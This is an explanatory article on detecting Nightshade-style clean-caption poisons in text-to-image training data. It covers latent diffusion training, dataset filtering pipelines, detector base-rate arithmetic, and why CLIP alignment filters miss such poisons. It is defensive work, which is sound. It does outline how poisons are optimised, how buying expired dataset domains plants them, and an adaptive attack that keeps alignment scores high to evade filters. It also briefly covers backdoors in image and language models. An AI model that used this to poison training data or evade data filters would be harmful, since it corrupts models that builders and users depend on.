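# Detecting Clean-Caption Poisons in Text-to-Image Training Data

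## What is a clean-caption poison, and how does it enter a training set?

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description. It learns to do this from a training set of captioned images, and the largest training sets come from the open web, where anyone can publish an image. Data poisoning means planting items in a training set to make the model fail in a way the attacker chose. A clean-caption poison is a captioned image that the attacker has altered slightly. A person still finds the caption accurate, but the model learns to draw something else for one of the caption's words. For example, an altered photograph of a dog with the caption "a dog on a lawn" may teach the model to draw a cat when a prompt includes the word "dog". Security researchers usually call this a "clean-label" poison.

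*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the University of Chicago, proposed the most studied method as a defence for artists and other content owners against web scrapers that ignore opt-out requests. A poisoned image may therefore come from an illustrator protecting a portfolio or from a vandal. Either way, an unknown and probably small number of images in the training set will teach the model the wrong thing, and their captions give no hint of it. These images are hard to spot because of what a model takes in when it trains on an image.

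### How a latent diffusion model learns

Many current text-to-image systems follow a design called latent diffusion, which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. This design has a latent encoder for images, a text encoder for captions, and a denoiser that learns to connect the two.

The latent encoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a small grid of numbers, the latent. A partner network, the decoder, turns a latent back into an image. In Qwen-Image, a model described in the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), the encoder turns each block of 8 by 8 pixels into one grid cell of 16 numbers, so an image of 512 by 512 pixels shrinks from 786,432 colour values to 65,536 numbers. Rombach and colleagues wanted the encoder to drop the fine detail that people cannot notice and keep the rest,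 so that the most compute-intensive part of training could work on far less data.

The text encoder turns the caption into a list of vectors. Rombach and colleagues trained their encoder together with the denoiser, while Qwen-Image uses a pretrained vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) without training it further.

Training then repeats one exercise an enormous number of times:

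1. The training program takes an image $x$ with its caption $y$ and encodes the image as a latent $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$.
2. It adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the latent. The amount depends on a randomly chosen step $t$, and the result is a noisy latent $z_t$.
3. The denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy latent, the step and the encoded caption $\tau_\theta(y)$, and predicts the noise.
4. The program compares the prediction with the noise it added, and adjusts the denoiser to make the error smaller.

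The quantity that training pushes down, the training loss, is the average squared error of that prediction:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{E}(x),\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\left\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\big(z_t,\,t,\,\tau_\theta(y)\big)\right\rVert_2^2\right]$$

When the noise is light, the denoiser can work mostly from what remains of the latent, but heavy noise leaves almost nothing of it, so the caption becomes the best available clue to the original. The denoiser learns which features go with which words from these heavily noised examples. To generate a picture, the program starts with pure noise and a user's prompt, uses the denoiser to remove the noise in steps, and passes the finished latent to the decoder.

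Training doesn't use the pixels after step 1, because the denoiser receives the latent instead of the photograph. A change to the image therefore affects training only to the extent that it changes the latent. How visible the change is to a person has no direct effect on training.

### From web page to training set

The images enter the training set through a long series of automatic steps. The early steps are best documented for LAION-5B, a public dataset that Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) built from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. They searched the pages for image tags with alt-text, a short description attached to an image for screen readers and search engines, and used that text as the caption. They downloaded the images, discarded pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data, and removed some redundant and potentially malicious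 files.

Schuhmann and colleagues then filtered the pairs by alignment, using CLIP. CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, that place both in a single feature space, where an image and a fitting description lie close together. The alignment score is the cosine similarity between the image's features and the text's. Dropping English pairs that scored below 0.28 and all others below 0.26 removed around 90% of some 50 billion pairs and left just under 6 billion.

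Later pipelines start from collections like this one and remove much more of the data. *Mage-Flow* (2026) reports reducing roughly 10 billion raw pairs to about 1.3 billion through filtering, duplicate removal and captioning, with some targeted additions for rare subjects. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed public account. It reports reducing 2.9 billion raw pairs to 103.8 million and lists how much each stage removed.

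| Stage in MONET | What goes | Images left |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sources | | 2.9 billion |
| First filters and merging | Small images, images with a low aesthetic score, exact or near-exact copies within a source | 121.1 million |
| Safety filters | Sexual and other unsafe content | 118.6 million |
| Duplicate removal across sources | Copies, including cropped, flipped or recoloured ones | 111.5 million |
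| Source and watermark filters | Remaining small images, stock-photo sites, watermarked images | 103.8 million |

Nearly all of the shrinkage happens at the top of the table, where images are filtered by size and by an aesthetic score (a model's estimate of how appealing an image looks). The later steps remove only 14.3% of the merged pool. None of these criteria has much to do with poison, and they may even favour it. Nightshade was meant for content owners, including people who publish large, attractive images, and a filter that discards small and ugly images could give their work a larger share of the training set than it had on the web. This is a guess based on the criteria, and nobody in these sources measured it.

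Duplicate removal may not keep poisoned images out of a training set. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) cites an estimate of 700 million duplicates in LAION-5B. Aubin and colleagues first remove repeated web addresses and compare perceptual hashes, which are short fingerprints that record only the coarse layout of light and dark. They then compare the outputs of an existing copy-detection network and treat any pair with a similarity above 0.75 as duplicates. From each group of duplicates, they keep the image with the highest resolution and aesthetic score. If the pool contains both a poisoned photograph and its untouched original, this process may well treat them as copies, but the selection rule doesn't specifically favor the original.

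Quality filters run next or at the same time. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* lists filters for blur, brightness, unnatural colour saturation, large uniform areas and overly complex texture. The texture filter is aimed at noise. The report also lists two alignment filters, which use CLIP-style models to discard pairs whose text and image do not match.

Many builders then recaption the images, using a vision-language model to write a new description of each one. Aubin and colleagues used four such models, some for short captions and some for long ones. The Qwen Team kept three groups of pairs, one with web captions, one with generated captions and one with a fusion of both, because web captions contain names of plants and cartoon characters that the captioning model cannot always supply.

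Finally, the training program encodes the surviving images into latents, and training begins. Aubin and colleagues encoded their images in advance and ship a latent with each one, which saves storage and time. Anyone who trains on those latents also trains on the ones encoded from poisoned images, and will not discover this by looking at the images.

An attacker can easily get an image into the start of this process by publishing it on a website with an honest description and waiting for a crawler. A less obvious route is to buy a domain that a dataset already links to. LAION-5B lists web addresses alongside its captions, and an address can change hands after the list appears. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes exploiting this on LAION-400M, an earlier LAION dataset, by searching for suitable captions whose image domains were for sale at a total of $1,000.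 An attacker who buys those domains can serve any image there but cannot change the captions, which are already fixed in the dataset. In the paper's test, 1,000 poisoned images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, were enough to flip the classification of a chosen image in 60% of cases. The test attacked a CLIP-style classifier, so the 60% figure does not carry over to text-to-image models. The same route into the training data does apply to them, and attackers who use it have an obvious interest in poisons that work with true captions because they cannot change the captions.

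### False captions and true ones

Suppose an attacker wants a model to draw cats when users ask for dogs. "Dog" is the targeted concept and "cat" is the destination concept.

A dirty-caption poison, the cruder kind, pairs an ordinary photograph of a cat with the caption "a photo of a dog". The image's latent correctly represents a cat, but the caption is false, and the denoiser learns from the combination. In a clean-caption poison, the photograph shows a dog and the caption mentions a dog, but a small change to the pixel values, called a perturbation, has moved the image's latent towards that of a cat. In both cases, the denoiser trains on much the same example, a cat-like latent paired with the word "dog".

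In a dirty-caption poison, the picture doesn't match its caption, and any person or program that compares the two can see this. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), which counts Nightshade among the clean-caption attacks, notes that this mismatch makes dirty-caption pairs more likely to be caught. The mismatch in a clean-caption poison is between the picture and its latent, which the usual filters never compare.

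Recaptioning can repair a false-caption poison, but it leaves a clean-caption poison intact. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) follows both kinds through a pipeline that includes a captioning model. The model describes the cat photograph as a cat, which replaces the false caption with a correct one. It describes the dog photograph as a dog, which is also correct but leaves the poison in the image. The paper's own attack, adversarial mislabelling, targets the captioning model by altering an image so that the model describes it wrongly.

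Backdoor attacks are outside the scope of this subject. In a backdoor attack, the model behaves normally until a prompt contains a secret trigger. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) describes a recent example in which a trigger word combined with a particular concept redirects the output, while the same concept without the trigger yields ordinary pictures. In this case the attacker fine-tunes a finished model and redistributes it, so someone assembling a training set from the web never encounters the poisoned pairs. Clean-caption poisons of the Nightshade type need no trigger and aim to spoil the images that any user gets when prompting with an ordinary word.

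The meaning of "target concept" varies between these papers. Wu and colleagues use it for the corrupted word and call the thing drawn in its place the "reference concept", whereas *Awakening the Hydra* uses "target concept" for the thing drawn.

### Nightshade

Shan and colleagues first circulated their paper in October 2023, and a security conference published it in 2024. Their construction starts from two images: a photograph $x$ of the targeted concept, such as a dog, and an image $x'$ of the destination concept, such as a cat. It then looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that brings the features of the altered dog photograph as close as possible to the features of the cat image, while the visible change stays under a limit. As a formula:

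$$\min_{\delta}\; D\big(F(x+\delta),\,F(x')\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P(x,\,x+\delta)\le p$$

Here $F$ is the image feature extractor of the text-to-image model, which in a latent diffusion model is the latent encoder. $D$ is a distance between two sets of features. $P$ is a perceptual measure that estimates how different two images look to a person, and $p$ is the largest difference the attacker will accept. The formula does not include the caption, which stays true after the image is altered.

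This has a solution even though the latent encoder is supposed to discard what people cannot notice. The encoder was trained to compress and faithfully reconstruct ordinary images, which guarantees nothing about images that someone has deliberately searched for. A neural network's output can change greatly in response to certain coordinated patterns of tiny changes across an image's hundreds of thousands of colour values, even if random changes of the same size do almost nothing. Random noise would hardly ever produce such a pattern, but an optimisation procedure with access to the encoder can find one.

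The group tested the attack on a latent diffusion model that they trained from scratch and on three published models, Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd IF. They used continued training for the published models, which means training an already capable model further on additional images. In each test, they mixed poisons into clean images, trained the model and prompted it for the targeted concept. A CLIP-based classifier and human raters then judged the resulting images. About 100 poisons were enough to take over a concept in continued training on 100,000 clean images (the main text's figure; an appendix gives 50,000). It took 500 to 1,000 dirty-caption poisons to produce a comparable effect.

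Shan and colleagues also found that poisoning one word corrupted related words, so an attack on "dog" affected words like "puppy" and "husky". When they attacked a moderate number of unrelated concepts at once, the model's output degraded for prompts in general.

These results come from models of 2022 and 2023, in a setting that favored the attacker. A hundred poisons among 100,000 images are one in a thousand, but among two billion images they are only one in twenty million, and the continued-training experiments do not show that they would have any effect at that ratio. The experiments do establish a danger when existing models are updated or fine-tuned on new web images, which is a common way to improve a model but not the only way to build one.

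Researchers disagree about how well a poison made for one model works on another. Shan and colleagues had already tested this when Wu and colleagues wrote, in passing, that clean-caption poisons computed for one model probably have little effect on others because the perturbation depends on a particular feature space. Shan and colleagues found that success fell when the attacker's model differed from the trainer's but remained substantial. Their measurement should count for more, at least for the models they tested. For newer models, the effect may partly depend on whether they share an encoder. Qwen-Image, for instance, uses the latent encoder of an earlier video model, Wan 2.1, with its weights unchanged. Models with very different denoisers can therefore share the one component that the perturbation has to fool.

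### Why a hundred can be enough

Shan and colleagues report that poisoning attacks before theirs typically needed poisons amounting to nearly 20% of the training set, which would be infeasible for a set of billions of images. They argue that the number of poisons should not be compared with the size of the whole training set.

A model learns from billions of images, but only a small fraction of them relate to a given word. Shan and colleagues put the number of training images for a specific concept generally in the thousands. An attacker who wants to corrupt "dog" therefore competes only with the clean dog images. Suppose one image in a thousand shows a dog. Then a set of 100,000 images contains about 100 clean dog images, and 100 poisons would equal them in number.

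That explains why a few hundred poisons might be enough, but not why Nightshade needs only a fifth or a tenth as many as a dirty-caption attack, which competes with the same clean dog images. Nightshade's poisons also affect training more consistently. Each training example shifts the denoiser's parameters in some direction. Natural cat photographs with the caption "dog" vary in the cat's age, its distance from the camera and the lighting. They all shift the word "dog" towards cats, but each also shifts it towards its own pose and background. These shifts partly cancel out, so the attacker needs more images. Nightshade optimises all its poisons towards a consistent set of cat features, so their updates add up and each poison has a larger effect.

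The clean dog photographs are natural images, so they have the same scatter as the dirty-caption cats. A small, well-coordinated group of poisons can therefore outweigh a larger number of clean images. A defender may have to find a very small number of poisons, but because they all pull the model in one direction, they share a property that a detector could look for.

### How to score a detector

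Three numbers describe how well a filter finds poisons, and papers do not always report all of them.

- Recall is the share of poisoned images that the filter catches.
- The false-positive rate is the share of clean images that it wrongly flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged images that really are poisoned.

A filter tested on 1,000 poisoned and 1,000 clean images might flag 900 of the poisoned ones and 50 of the clean ones. Its recall would then be 90%, its false-positive rate 5%, and its precision 900 out of 950, or about 95%. Most filters score each image and flag everything beyond some cut-off. The builder can raise recall by moving the cut-off, but this usually raises the false-positive rate too. Recall therefore means little without the false-positive rate, because a filter that flags every image has perfect recall.

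Precision depends on the share of poisoned images in the dataset as well as on the filter. The 95% above is high in large part because half the test set is poisoned, and the same filter would have far lower precision on a web corpus in which poisons are rare. Calculating any of the three numbers also requires knowing which images are poisoned. Researchers know this in an experiment because they made the poisons themselves, but nobody knows it for a fresh crawl. A builder who filters a crawl can count the flagged images but can't directly count the poisons that the filter missed.

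## How rare are the poisons, and what does rarity do to a filter?

The filter with 95% precision had an easy test because half of the test images were poisoned. Suppose instead that an attacker has put 300 poisoned dragon pictures into a training set of 600 million images. The 300 is made up, since nobody knows how many poisons a real crawl contains. Suppose also that the builder has a better filter, with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

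The filter catches 297 of the 300 poisons. It also flags 6 million clean images, or 1% of them, so about one flagged image in 20,000 is a poison.

### The precision formula

Write $r$ for recall, $f$ for the false-positive rate and $\pi$ for the share of poison in the dataset. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

The numerator is the share of all images that are poisoned and caught. The denominator is that share plus the share that are clean and wrongly flagged. Doctors use the same formula to work out how likely it is that a patient who tests positive has the disease. Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000) apply it to very rare disorders in *The First Positive*.

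Before filtering, the example has odds of one poison to 2 million clean images. Whatever the dataset, the filter multiplies those odds by $r/f$, which is 99 here. That would give 99% precision if half the images were poisons, but in this example it leaves about one poison for every 20,000 clean images flagged. To reach 50% precision on this dataset, the builder would need a false-positive rate of about one in 2 million. Better recall would hardly help, since only three poisons are left to catch.

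How bad this is depends on what the builder does with the flagged images. Throwing them all away would remove 1% of the dataset, including nearly all the poison. Builders already discard far more than that for being small or ugly, so this could be worthwhile, provided the 6 million clean images lost aren't concentrated in some style or subject the model needs.

The builder could not use the same filter's flag count to tell whether anyone had attacked the dataset, let alone which word the attacker was targeting. With no poison at all, the filter would flag about 6 million images, and chance alone would move that count by a couple of thousand either way. An extra 297 flags would be too few to distinguish from that variation.

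Computer security researchers have run into this problem repeatedly. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands that produced far more false positives than its developers expected. They later attributed this to the rarity of real attacks. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) puts the false-alarm rate of most machine-learning intrusion detectors at around one in a hundred, with rare exceptions near one in a thousand. These systems monitor computer networks, not image collections, but even one in a thousand would be about 2,000 times too high for the dragon example.

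Published results can unintentionally hide the problem, because a test set needs enough poisons to measure recall. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends precision and recall for detecting rare events, but cautions that both can mislead when the test set contains too many of those events. Shan and colleagues tested filters against Nightshade and against dirty-caption poisons at a false-positive rate of 10%. The precision they report is only possible if poisons made up between a quarter and a half of the test images. At that false-positive rate, a filter would flag 60 million out of 600 million clean images.

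The false-positive rate and recall carry over to a new dataset better than precision does, though neither is guaranteed to. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) adds that both rates must come from the same detector, with the same decision rule, on the same test set.

### Searching one concept at a time

All 300 of the attacker's images have the word "dragon" in their captions. If the builder runs the filter only on images with "dragon" in the caption, it still checks every poison but skips most of the clean images.

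Shan and colleagues counted how often words occur in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million images that LAION selected for visual appeal. "Dragon" occurs in 0.049% of the captions, or about 294,000 images. If the filter checks only those images, it flags 2,940 clean images along with the 297 poisons, and its precision rises from 0.005% to about 9%.

They measured concept frequency in two ways. The first counts captions that contain the word itself, and the second also counts captions with closely related words, which they identified by distance in the feature space of CLIP's text encoder. The last column below shows the results of applying the example filter to the images whose captions contain the word, assuming 300 poisons each time.

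| Word | Captions with the word | Captions with the word or related words | Images with the word | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| night | 0.22% | 1.69% | 1,320,000 | 2% |
| portrait | 0.17% | 3.28% | 1,020,000 | 3% |
| dragon | 0.049% | 0.104% | 294,000 | 9% |
| neon | 0.024% | 0.93% | 144,000 | 17% |
| alien | 0.0087% | 0.012% | 52,000 | 36% |

Even "night" appears in only about one caption in 450. More than 92% of the concepts counted each appear in less than 0.04% of captions, or fewer than 240,000 images, so the example filter would do at least as well on most concepts as it does on dragons.

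At 9% precision, the filter flags about 3,200 images, of which one in eleven is a poison. That is few enough to run a slower, more careful test on each one. Human review would achieve much less, because a clean-caption poison looks like a dragon to people too.

All of this requires the builder to know which word to search. Without a tip-off, they would have to search every concept in turn, and the false positives would add up to the original 6 million again, or more if the same image is counted under several words. The builder can instead look for a concept with an unusually high share of flags. For dragons, the filter should flag about 2,940 clean images, give or take 54 by chance, so an extra 297 flags would stand out clearly.

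But this only works if the builder knows the filter's false-positive rate on clean dragon pictures very precisely. If the rate were 1.1% instead of 1%, the filter would flag about 290 more clean images. Dragon pictures are mostly paintings and computer renderings, so a filter tuned on photographs probably has a different error rate on them. The builder therefore needs a separate baseline for each concept, measured on images they have good reason to trust.

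They also need to find the right images first. A search for "dragon" misses a poison captioned "a winged serpent over a castle". Adding related words expands the search to about 624,000 images and cuts precision to between 4% and 5%.

### Would 300 poisons do anything?

The poisons in the example may be too few to work if the builder trains a model from scratch on all 600 million images. Shan and colleagues found that, averaged across concepts, Nightshade needed poisons equal to about 2% of the clean images related to the concept. For 624,000 dragon-related images, that is about 12,500 poisons, roughly forty times as many as in the example.

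An attack of that size is much easier to find. If all 12,500 images have "dragon" in their captions, they make up about 4% of the images with that word. The example filter would catch 12,375 of them and flag 2,940 clean images, for a precision of about 81%. Precision across the whole dataset would be only 0.2%, so the builder would still want to search by concept. Adding so many images may also noticeably increase how often "dragon" appears in captions.

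The figure of 12,500 is a rough guess, because the 2% comes from the small model that the group trained from scratch on about a million images, and the dataset here is 600 times larger. Nobody has checked whether the ratio holds at that size.

Some evidence from language models suggests that the number of poisons an attack needs may not grow with the size of the training set. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports fine-tuning experiments with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 training examples. In all three cases, between 50 and 90 poisons were enough for a success rate above 80%. If text-to-image models behaved the same way, 300 poisons might be plenty.

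The comparison is weakened, however, by the fact that the language-model attacks were backdoors, which respond to a trigger. Ordinary training data contains few or no examples of the trigger, so adding more of it does little to make the model unlearn the attack. In an attack on an ordinary word such as "dragon", more clean data brings more clean dragon images for the poisons to compete with. The 2% ratio is therefore the better guide to that kind of attack, though it shouldn't be relied on at 600 million images. The number of poisons needed in the language-model experiments also depended on training settings. It rose from 20 to 90 when the experimenters cut the learning rate (how far each update moves the model) to a sixteenth.

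When a model continues training on 100,000 new images, about 100 poisons can be enough for an attack to succeed. At the LAION-Aesthetic frequency, such a batch would contain only about 49 clean dragon images. On the entire batch, the example filter catches 99 poisons and flags about 1,000 clean images, so its precision is again about 9%. On the dragon images alone, it flags the same 99 poisons and perhaps one clean image.

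So a hundred poisons are known to work in a setting where a decent filter has a reasonable chance of finding them. The 300 poisons in 600 million images are nearly impossible to pick out, but they may also be too few to matter. An attacker who wants to affect both kinds of training could publish thousands of poisons and let each builder's crawler collect some.

### What a test with no false positives proves

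A filter that never flagged a clean image would solve the false-positive problem, and *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) reports a detector that comes very close. The detector, a neural network trained on images altered with publicly available protection tools, caught 99.98% of Nightshade images and correctly passed 100% of the clean ones.

If a filter's specificity is 100%, every image it flags is a real poison, however rare poisons are. But a test on a limited number of images can't establish that the false-positive rate is exactly zero. If the true rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no false positives among $n$ clean images is $(1-f)^n$, or roughly $e^{-fn}$, which falls to 5% when $fn$ is about 3. A test with no false positives is therefore consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate as high as $3/n$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability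 of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who were claiming complication rates of zero.

The rule implies the following for the 300 dragon poisons, if the filter has 99% recall and a true false-positive rate at the upper limit.

| Clean test images, none flagged | Highest plausible false-positive rate | Clean images flagged in 600 million | Precision, whole dataset | Precision, "dragon" captions only |
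|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1,800,000 | 0.02% | 25% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 180,000 | 0.2% | 77% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 18,000 | 1.6% | 97% |
| 6,000,000 | 0.00005% | 300 | 50% | over 99% |

To be confident of 50% precision across the whole dataset, a builder would have to test the filter on 6 million clean images without a false alarm. The same test for a search of dragon captions would need only about 3,000 clean dragon images. A laboratory can run this smaller test, which is another, probably underrated, advantage of searching by concept.

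The true rate could well be much lower than the upper limit. Smith and colleagues worked through a real case of this kind, in which the newborn child of one of them tested positive for a disorder that affects about one baby in 250,000. The test had produced no positive results in 13,000 earlier babies. The baby certainly had the disorder if the false-positive rate was zero, but the probability was 1.7% if the rate was at the upper limit of 3 in 13,000.

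A range from 1.7% to 100% is no use to a parent, so they combined the record with a prior estimate. They started with a guess of one false positive in 1,000 tests, weighted as if it came from 1,000 actual tests. Adding the 13,000 real tests lowered the estimate to one in 14,000, which put the probability of disease at 5.3%. Follow-up tests showed that the baby was healthy and that the result was the test's first false positive.

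A dataset builder can do the same. If the builder starts from the same guess and the filter raises no false alarms on 10,000 clean images, the estimated false-alarm rate is one in 11,000. At that rate, the filter would wrongly flag about 55,000 of 600 million images, and its precision would be roughly 0.5%. A more optimistic starting guess would raise the estimated precision, but the builder would need a reason for it.

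Neither calculation helps if the test images differ from the images in the crawl. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Training-Time Image Protection in Diffusion Models*, Martin, Chan and Ma added artificial noise to a clean image and ran LightShed on the resulting variants. It flagged 77.1% of the variants with ordinary Gaussian noise and none of those with the same kind of noise enlarged fourfold. This small experiment with synthetic noise doesn't give a false-positive rate for web images, but it suggests that a detector that flags nothing in one set of clean images could still flag many grainy photographs or scanned prints.

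The safest test would use a random sample of the crawl, but a fresh crawl may contain the poisons the builder is looking for. An archived copy of an older crawl could avoid this problem. Images downloaded before Nightshade existed can't contain Nightshade poisons, so any that the filter flags as Nightshade are false positives. The archive has to contain the image files, not just their web addresses, because those addresses may now serve different images.

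## Why do image-text alignment scores miss them?

Most builders already use a filter that compares each image with its caption. In a test by Shan and colleagues, this kind of alignment filter caught nearly all the dirty-caption poisons but only about half of Nightshade's, which was too few to stop the attack.

### How CLIP learns to score a pair

The filter is usually CLIP or a similar model such as SigLIP. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which OpenAI researchers trained on about 400 million pairs of images and accompanying text from the internet instead of on hand-assigned labels. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), they searched for pairs whose text matched one of roughly 500,000 queries and included up to 20,000 pairs per query, so that common subjects would not crowd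 out the rest.

In each training step, the program takes a batch of $B$ pairs. The image encoder $\mathcal{V}$ turns each image $x_i$ into a list of numbers, and the text encoder $\mathcal{T}$ does the same for each caption $y_j$. The program then computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption in the batch:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\langle \mathcal{V}(x_i),\, \mathcal{T}(y_j)\rangle}{\lVert \mathcal{V}(x_i)\rVert\,\lVert \mathcal{T}(y_j)\rVert}$$

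This is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training raises the similarity of the true pairs relative to all the mismatched ones, by reducing the loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\kappa}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\kappa}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\kappa}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\kappa}}\right]$$

The first term is small when an image is closer to its own caption than to the others, and the second is small when a caption is closer to its own image than to the others. The number $\kappa$ controls how sharply the loss separates near misses from clear misses, and training adjusts it along with the encoders.

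Suppose a batch contains a photograph with the caption "a dog on a lawn". To pick that caption out of thousands, the image encoder has to detect the dog and the lawn. The exact value of a pixel in the grass is almost never useful, because captions don't mention it.

The alignment score is the similarity between an image and its own caption, not the probability that the caption is true. Cut-offs near 0.3 are normal, even though the maximum is 1.

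### Where pipelines put the cut-off

LAION dropped every pair that scored below 0.3 from its first large dataset, described in *LAION-400M* (2021). It chose this threshold by inspecting examples, and used slightly lower cut-offs for LAION-5B. In *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) compared filters more systematically. They collected 12.8 billion pairs from Common Crawl and trained a new CLIP model on what each filter kept. Among filters that used only alignment scores, the one that produced the best model kept about the top 30% of pairs.

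| Dataset | CLIP version | Lowest score kept | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LAION-400M* | CLIP | 0.30 | 413 million |
| LAION-5B, English captions | ViT-B/32 | 0.28 | 2.32 billion |
| LAION-5B, other captions | Multilingual ViT-B/32 | 0.26 | 3.53 billion |
| DataComp, top 30% | ViT-L/14 | 0.243 | 3.8 billion |
| DataComp-1B, top 30% plus a filter on image content | ViT-L/14 | 0.243 | 1.4 billion |

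The 0.243 comes from *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), an audit of this kind of filtering. With ViT-B/32, the smaller version of CLIP that LAION used, the top 30% of the same pool starts at 0.281. A cut-off therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which model computed the score. The share it keeps also depends on the pool, since LAION's similar cut-offs kept only about 10% of its candidates.

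Practice has become less uniform since then. *Yuan-TecSwin* (2025) describes a text-to-image pipeline that drops pairs scoring below 0.20 on a multilingual CLIP model. The Qwen Team applied its two alignment filters only to pairs with web captions, not to those with generated or fused captions (*Qwen-Image Technical Report*). The synthetic-image pipeline in *BlendFusion* (2026) includes an optional CLIP cut-off after captioning. The pipeline in *WaiT for the Signal* (2026) uses SigLIP 2 to look for watermarks, by comparing each image with phrases such as "an image with a watermark", and then recaptions every image it keeps.

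The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) removed duplicates and AI-generated images from its dataset and deliberately filtered no further. But about 1.2 billion of its roughly 3 billion images came from ReLAION, a cleaned version of LAION-5B, and had already passed LAION's alignment cut-off in 2022. An old alignment filter can therefore still shape a new dataset whose builders use none of their own.

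### What the filter caught

Shan and colleagues favored the defender by assuming that the defender knew how the attacker made the poisons and which model the attacker used. They made 300 poisons for each concept, covering both objects and art styles, and set the alignment filter to flag 10% of clean LAION images. The first two rows below show their results, and the rest follow by arithmetic.

| | Dirty-caption poisons | Nightshade poisons |
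|---|---|---|
| Recall | 89% | 47% |
| Precision | 91% | 63% |
| Clean images per poison in the test | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| Poisons left out of 300 | 33 | 159 |
| Increase in poisons needed to offset the filter | 9.1 times | 1.9 times |

Removing everything the filter flagged lowered Nightshade's success rate by less than 4%. The group's other results for SDXL help explain why. The attack succeeded 85% of the time with 100 poisons, 96% with 200 and 97% with 300, so going from 300 poisons to 159 should lower the success rate only slightly. Even 50 poisons produced a success rate of 70% to 80%, and the filter would have to catch 250 of the 300, or 83%, to leave only 50.

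The last row of the table shows how many images an attacker who expects the filter has to publish. Getting 100 Nightshade images past it takes about 190, while a dirty-caption attacker who needs 500 survivors has to publish about 4,500. The filter is therefore a serious obstacle to the cruder dirty-caption attack.

The third row comes from rearranging the precision formula. With recall $r$, false-positive rate $f$ and precision $P$,

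$$\frac{\text{clean images}}{\text{poisons}} = \frac{r\,(1-P)}{f\,P}$$

The test data contained about 2.8 clean images per poison for Nightshade, from $0.47 \times 0.37 / (0.10 \times 0.63)$, and about 0.9 for the dirty-caption poisons. A web crawl would contain far more clean images per poison.

The two precision figures shouldn't be compared directly because they imply different ratios of clean to poisoned images, though averaging across concepts could explain some of that difference. With one clean image per poison in both tests, precision would have been about 82% for Nightshade and about 90% for the dirty-caption poisons. Recall is the fairer comparison because both tests used the same false-positive rate.

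A recall of 47% is still well above the 10% that flagging images at random would catch, so something about Nightshade images tends to lower their alignment scores. The most likely cause is the perturbation. Poor captions are an unlikely cause because Shan and colleagues built the poisons from LAION-5B pairs, which had already passed a CLIP filter. Scoring each poison alongside its unperturbed original would show whether the perturbation lowers the score.

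### Why the score stays high

Nightshade's perturbation gives a dog photograph cat-like features in the text-to-image model's own encoder. The filter uses a different network, CLIP's image encoder. Nightshade doesn't use CLIP's image features when computing the perturbation, so the photograph's CLIP features still mostly correspond to a dog. They match the caption well, and the filter keeps the pair. The choice of captions probably also helps the pair pass, because Nightshade favours captions that CLIP-style text features place close to the word "dog", and these are about the dog and little else.

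With $\mathcal{E}$ for the latent encoder, $\delta$ for the perturbation and $x'$ for the cat image, the attacker wants two things to be true at once:

$$\mathcal{E}(x+\delta) \approx \mathcal{E}(x') \qquad\text{and}\qquad s(x+\delta,\,y) \approx s(x,\,y)$$

Nightshade optimises its images to poison the model, and their high alignment scores are a side effect. The recall of 47% suggests that the scores do not always stay high. An adaptive attack could optimise for both by adding a penalty whenever the alignment score drops. The attacker could compute that penalty because many CLIP models are public, and such an attack might push recall below 47%. The extra condition would probably make the perturbation weaker or more visible, but experiments would have to show how much weaker.

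Some evidence supports the role of the latent encoder. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) reports fine-tuning a diffusion model on 10,000 LAION-Aesthetic images with varying shares of Nightshade poisons. The attack worked even at low shares with the standard Stable Diffusion encoder, but the model kept generating the right subjects when it used an encoder trained to resist small perturbations. Replacing the encoder was enough to stop the attack, so the poison must act through the encoder. However, the experiment doesn't test CLIP.

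The perturbation barely moves CLIP's features, and Shan and colleagues think the likely reason is that the two encoders learned different tasks. Alignment models such as CLIP learn to match pictures with text, so they focus on high-level features, while the encoder in a text-to-image model learns to reconstruct the picture and may depend more on fine detail. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the images as recognisable to ordinary classifiers as well as to people, which fits this account.

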